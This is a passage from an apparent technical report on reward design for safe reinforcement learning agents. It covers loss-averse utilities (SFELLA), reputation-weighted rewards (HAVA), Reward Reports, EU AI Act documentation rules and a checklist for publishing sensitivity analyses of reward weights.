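Loss-averse utility functions replace the threshold with a curve. One of them, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), transforms each objective x separately and adds up the results:

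f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Each additional unit of gain adds less than the one before, while each additional unit of loss subtracts more. A gain of 4 counts as 1.6, and a loss of 4 counts as −53.6.

The developers of SFELLA compared it with a thresholded ordering in four small grid worlds. In one, an agent delivers bottles along a corridor. If it carries two at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping and breaking one at each step along the way. After 5,000 training episodes both methods performed well, but in some runs the thresholded agent stopped improving at the task around episode 2,000 and only caught up around episode 4,000. SFELLA always gave the task some weight, so its agents learned faster. Faster learning matters if the agent has to train in a setting where its mistakes do real damage.

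The developers also expected SFELLA to handle rescaling better when they multiplied the safety signal by factors from 0.01 to 100, but the results were mixed. SFELLA did better than the thresholded ordering in 5 of the 16 rescaled tests and worse in 2, and it performed poorly when the factor was 100. In a box-pushing puzzle, the thresholded ordering did better overall.

SFELLA has no explicit weights, but the choice of units has a similar effect. Suppose the delivery company applies it to the task score and to minus the number of injuries. If injuries are counted per 1,000 trips, Slow scores 0.96 and Fast scores −102.6. If the same injuries are counted per trip, Slow scores 4.39 and Fast scores 4.61, so the company would choose Fast instead. A designer who replaces weights with a curve such as SFELLA should vary the units and the zero point, which determines what counts as a loss.

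### Rewards that depend on past conduct

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the task reward by the agent's "reputation", a number w between 0 and 1 that reflects its record of following norms. It divides norms into mandatory rules, such as speed limits, and social norms learned from examples of people's behaviour. If the agent picks an action that breaks a mandatory rule, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. The agent can break social norms, but doing so lowers its reputation.

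The reputation falls at once after a violation and recovers gradually while the agent complies:

next w = min(w + α·(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ)

Here δ measures how well the latest action fits the norms, from 0 to 1, and α controls how quickly the reputation recovers. Recovery from 0 to 1 takes four compliant steps when α is 10, 15 when it is 0.5 and 45 when it is 0.1. A second setting, τ, is the distance from the norm at which the reputation drops to zero. The agent receives positive task rewards multiplied by w and negative ones by 2 − w.

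Varys and colleagues first calculated the returns of three routes across a small grid, where the social norm is to keep off the lawn.

| α | Steps to recover | Route with the worst violations | Route with milder violations | Route avoiding the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The best route changes twice as α falls, so α has switching points, as a reward weight does. But α is easier to tune in one respect. Once the compliant route is best, it stays best at every lower value, because lowering α never helps a route that breaks norms or hurts one that follows them all.

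In a second experiment, a simulated car had to cross a busy junction, with τ fixed at 1 km/h. The simulated human drivers it was supposed to resemble took 217 to 225 time steps. Cars trained with α at 10 or 0.5 took about 200. With α at 0.1, the cars took 225 steps on average, and their speeds did not differ significantly from those of the human drivers. Without the social norms, the car accelerated aggressively and finished in about 150 steps. With only the social norms, it drove through the junction without stopping.

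Both kinds of norm affected the driving, but the experiment tested only three values of α and one of τ. The choice of α was based on similarity to the simulated drivers, some of whom broke the speed limit. Different example drivers could lead to a different α.

The reputation formula also adds little penalty for violations in quick succession, because once w is at zero, another violation only delays the recovery. With α at 0.1, ten serious violations in a row reduce the agent's rewards for about 54 steps, while ten violations spaced well apart reduce them for about 450. An agent that has already broken a norm therefore has little incentive to stop while it still gains from breaking it. An audit of this method should measure how violations cluster as well as how many there are.

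### Writing the choices down

All of these methods still require someone to justify a number, so other people need to know what it is and why the designer chose it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes recording this in a Reward Report, a document that describes what a system optimises, which alternatives were feasible, what the designers expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. The paper's worked examples include a chatbot, a film recommender and a traffic-control system.

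A Reward Report, as set out in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, 2022), first describes the system and its deployment, then its goals and the reasons for using machine learning, its effects on different groups of people, its technical implementation and evaluation, and plans for maintenance. The designers update the report whenever they change the system or learn something new about it, so it serves as a changelog. This suits reward weights well, because changing one may leave no other visible trace in the software. The report would also give auditors a record of the designer's intentions, which they often lack.

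The EU's AI Act will require some of this information in the technical documentation that providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page gives the official list of contents. Point 2(b) covers the main design choices and the reasons for them, including the goal that the system optimises and how relevant its various "parameters" are. Other points cover test procedures, dated and signed test reports, possible discriminatory effects, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes and later changes to the system.

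The list does not explicitly require a sensitivity analysis. The annex does not define "parameters", which could mean reward weights, network parameters or the information the system uses about each person. A provider might therefore state and explain its weights without testing any others. A weight sweep would explain the weights' relevance much better, because it shows what each one does. Developers of general-purpose AI models face a similar requirement under Annex XI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

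The requirement for high-risk systems has not yet taken effect. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and simplifies documentation for smaller companies.

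Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended article does not specify whether a new reward weight counts as a significant change. A new weight that crosses a switching point should count, because the system may then harm different people.

### What a published sensitivity analysis should contain

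Annex IV does not require companies to publish their documentation, and a description of the reward is not enough for outsiders to check how the system behaves. A published analysis should include:

1. The full reward formula, with the unit of every term, the weights, any clipping or rescaling, the discount factor and the length of a time step.
2. The range tested for each weight, who proposed it and why, with a note of whether the analysts fixed it before seeing any results.
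3. Every setting they trained, including a baseline with no penalty and combinations in which several weights change together, and the number of seeds at each.
4. The task score and every harm at each setting, for each affected group and in plain units, with failed runs included and intervals that cover differences between seeds.
5. A table of weights and harms.
6. The worst-decile mean for each harm, the definition of an episode, and the results for a longer period such as a month.
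7. The location of each switching point, the behaviour on both sides of it, and how close the chosen weights are to the nearest one.
8. The same tests for whatever replaced or supplemented the weights, such as a cost limit, a threshold, a rate of forgiveness or a group of raters, and for the main technical settings.
9. The rule the company used to choose its final policy, and the policies it would have chosen under the worst-case rule, minimax regret and a cap on each harm.
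10. New test results for the exact agent the company deployed, and a list of the changes that would require a repeat of the analysis.
11. The separate task and harm totals for every test episode. A cyclists' group could then apply its own weights to the trained agents and see whether it would have chosen a different one.
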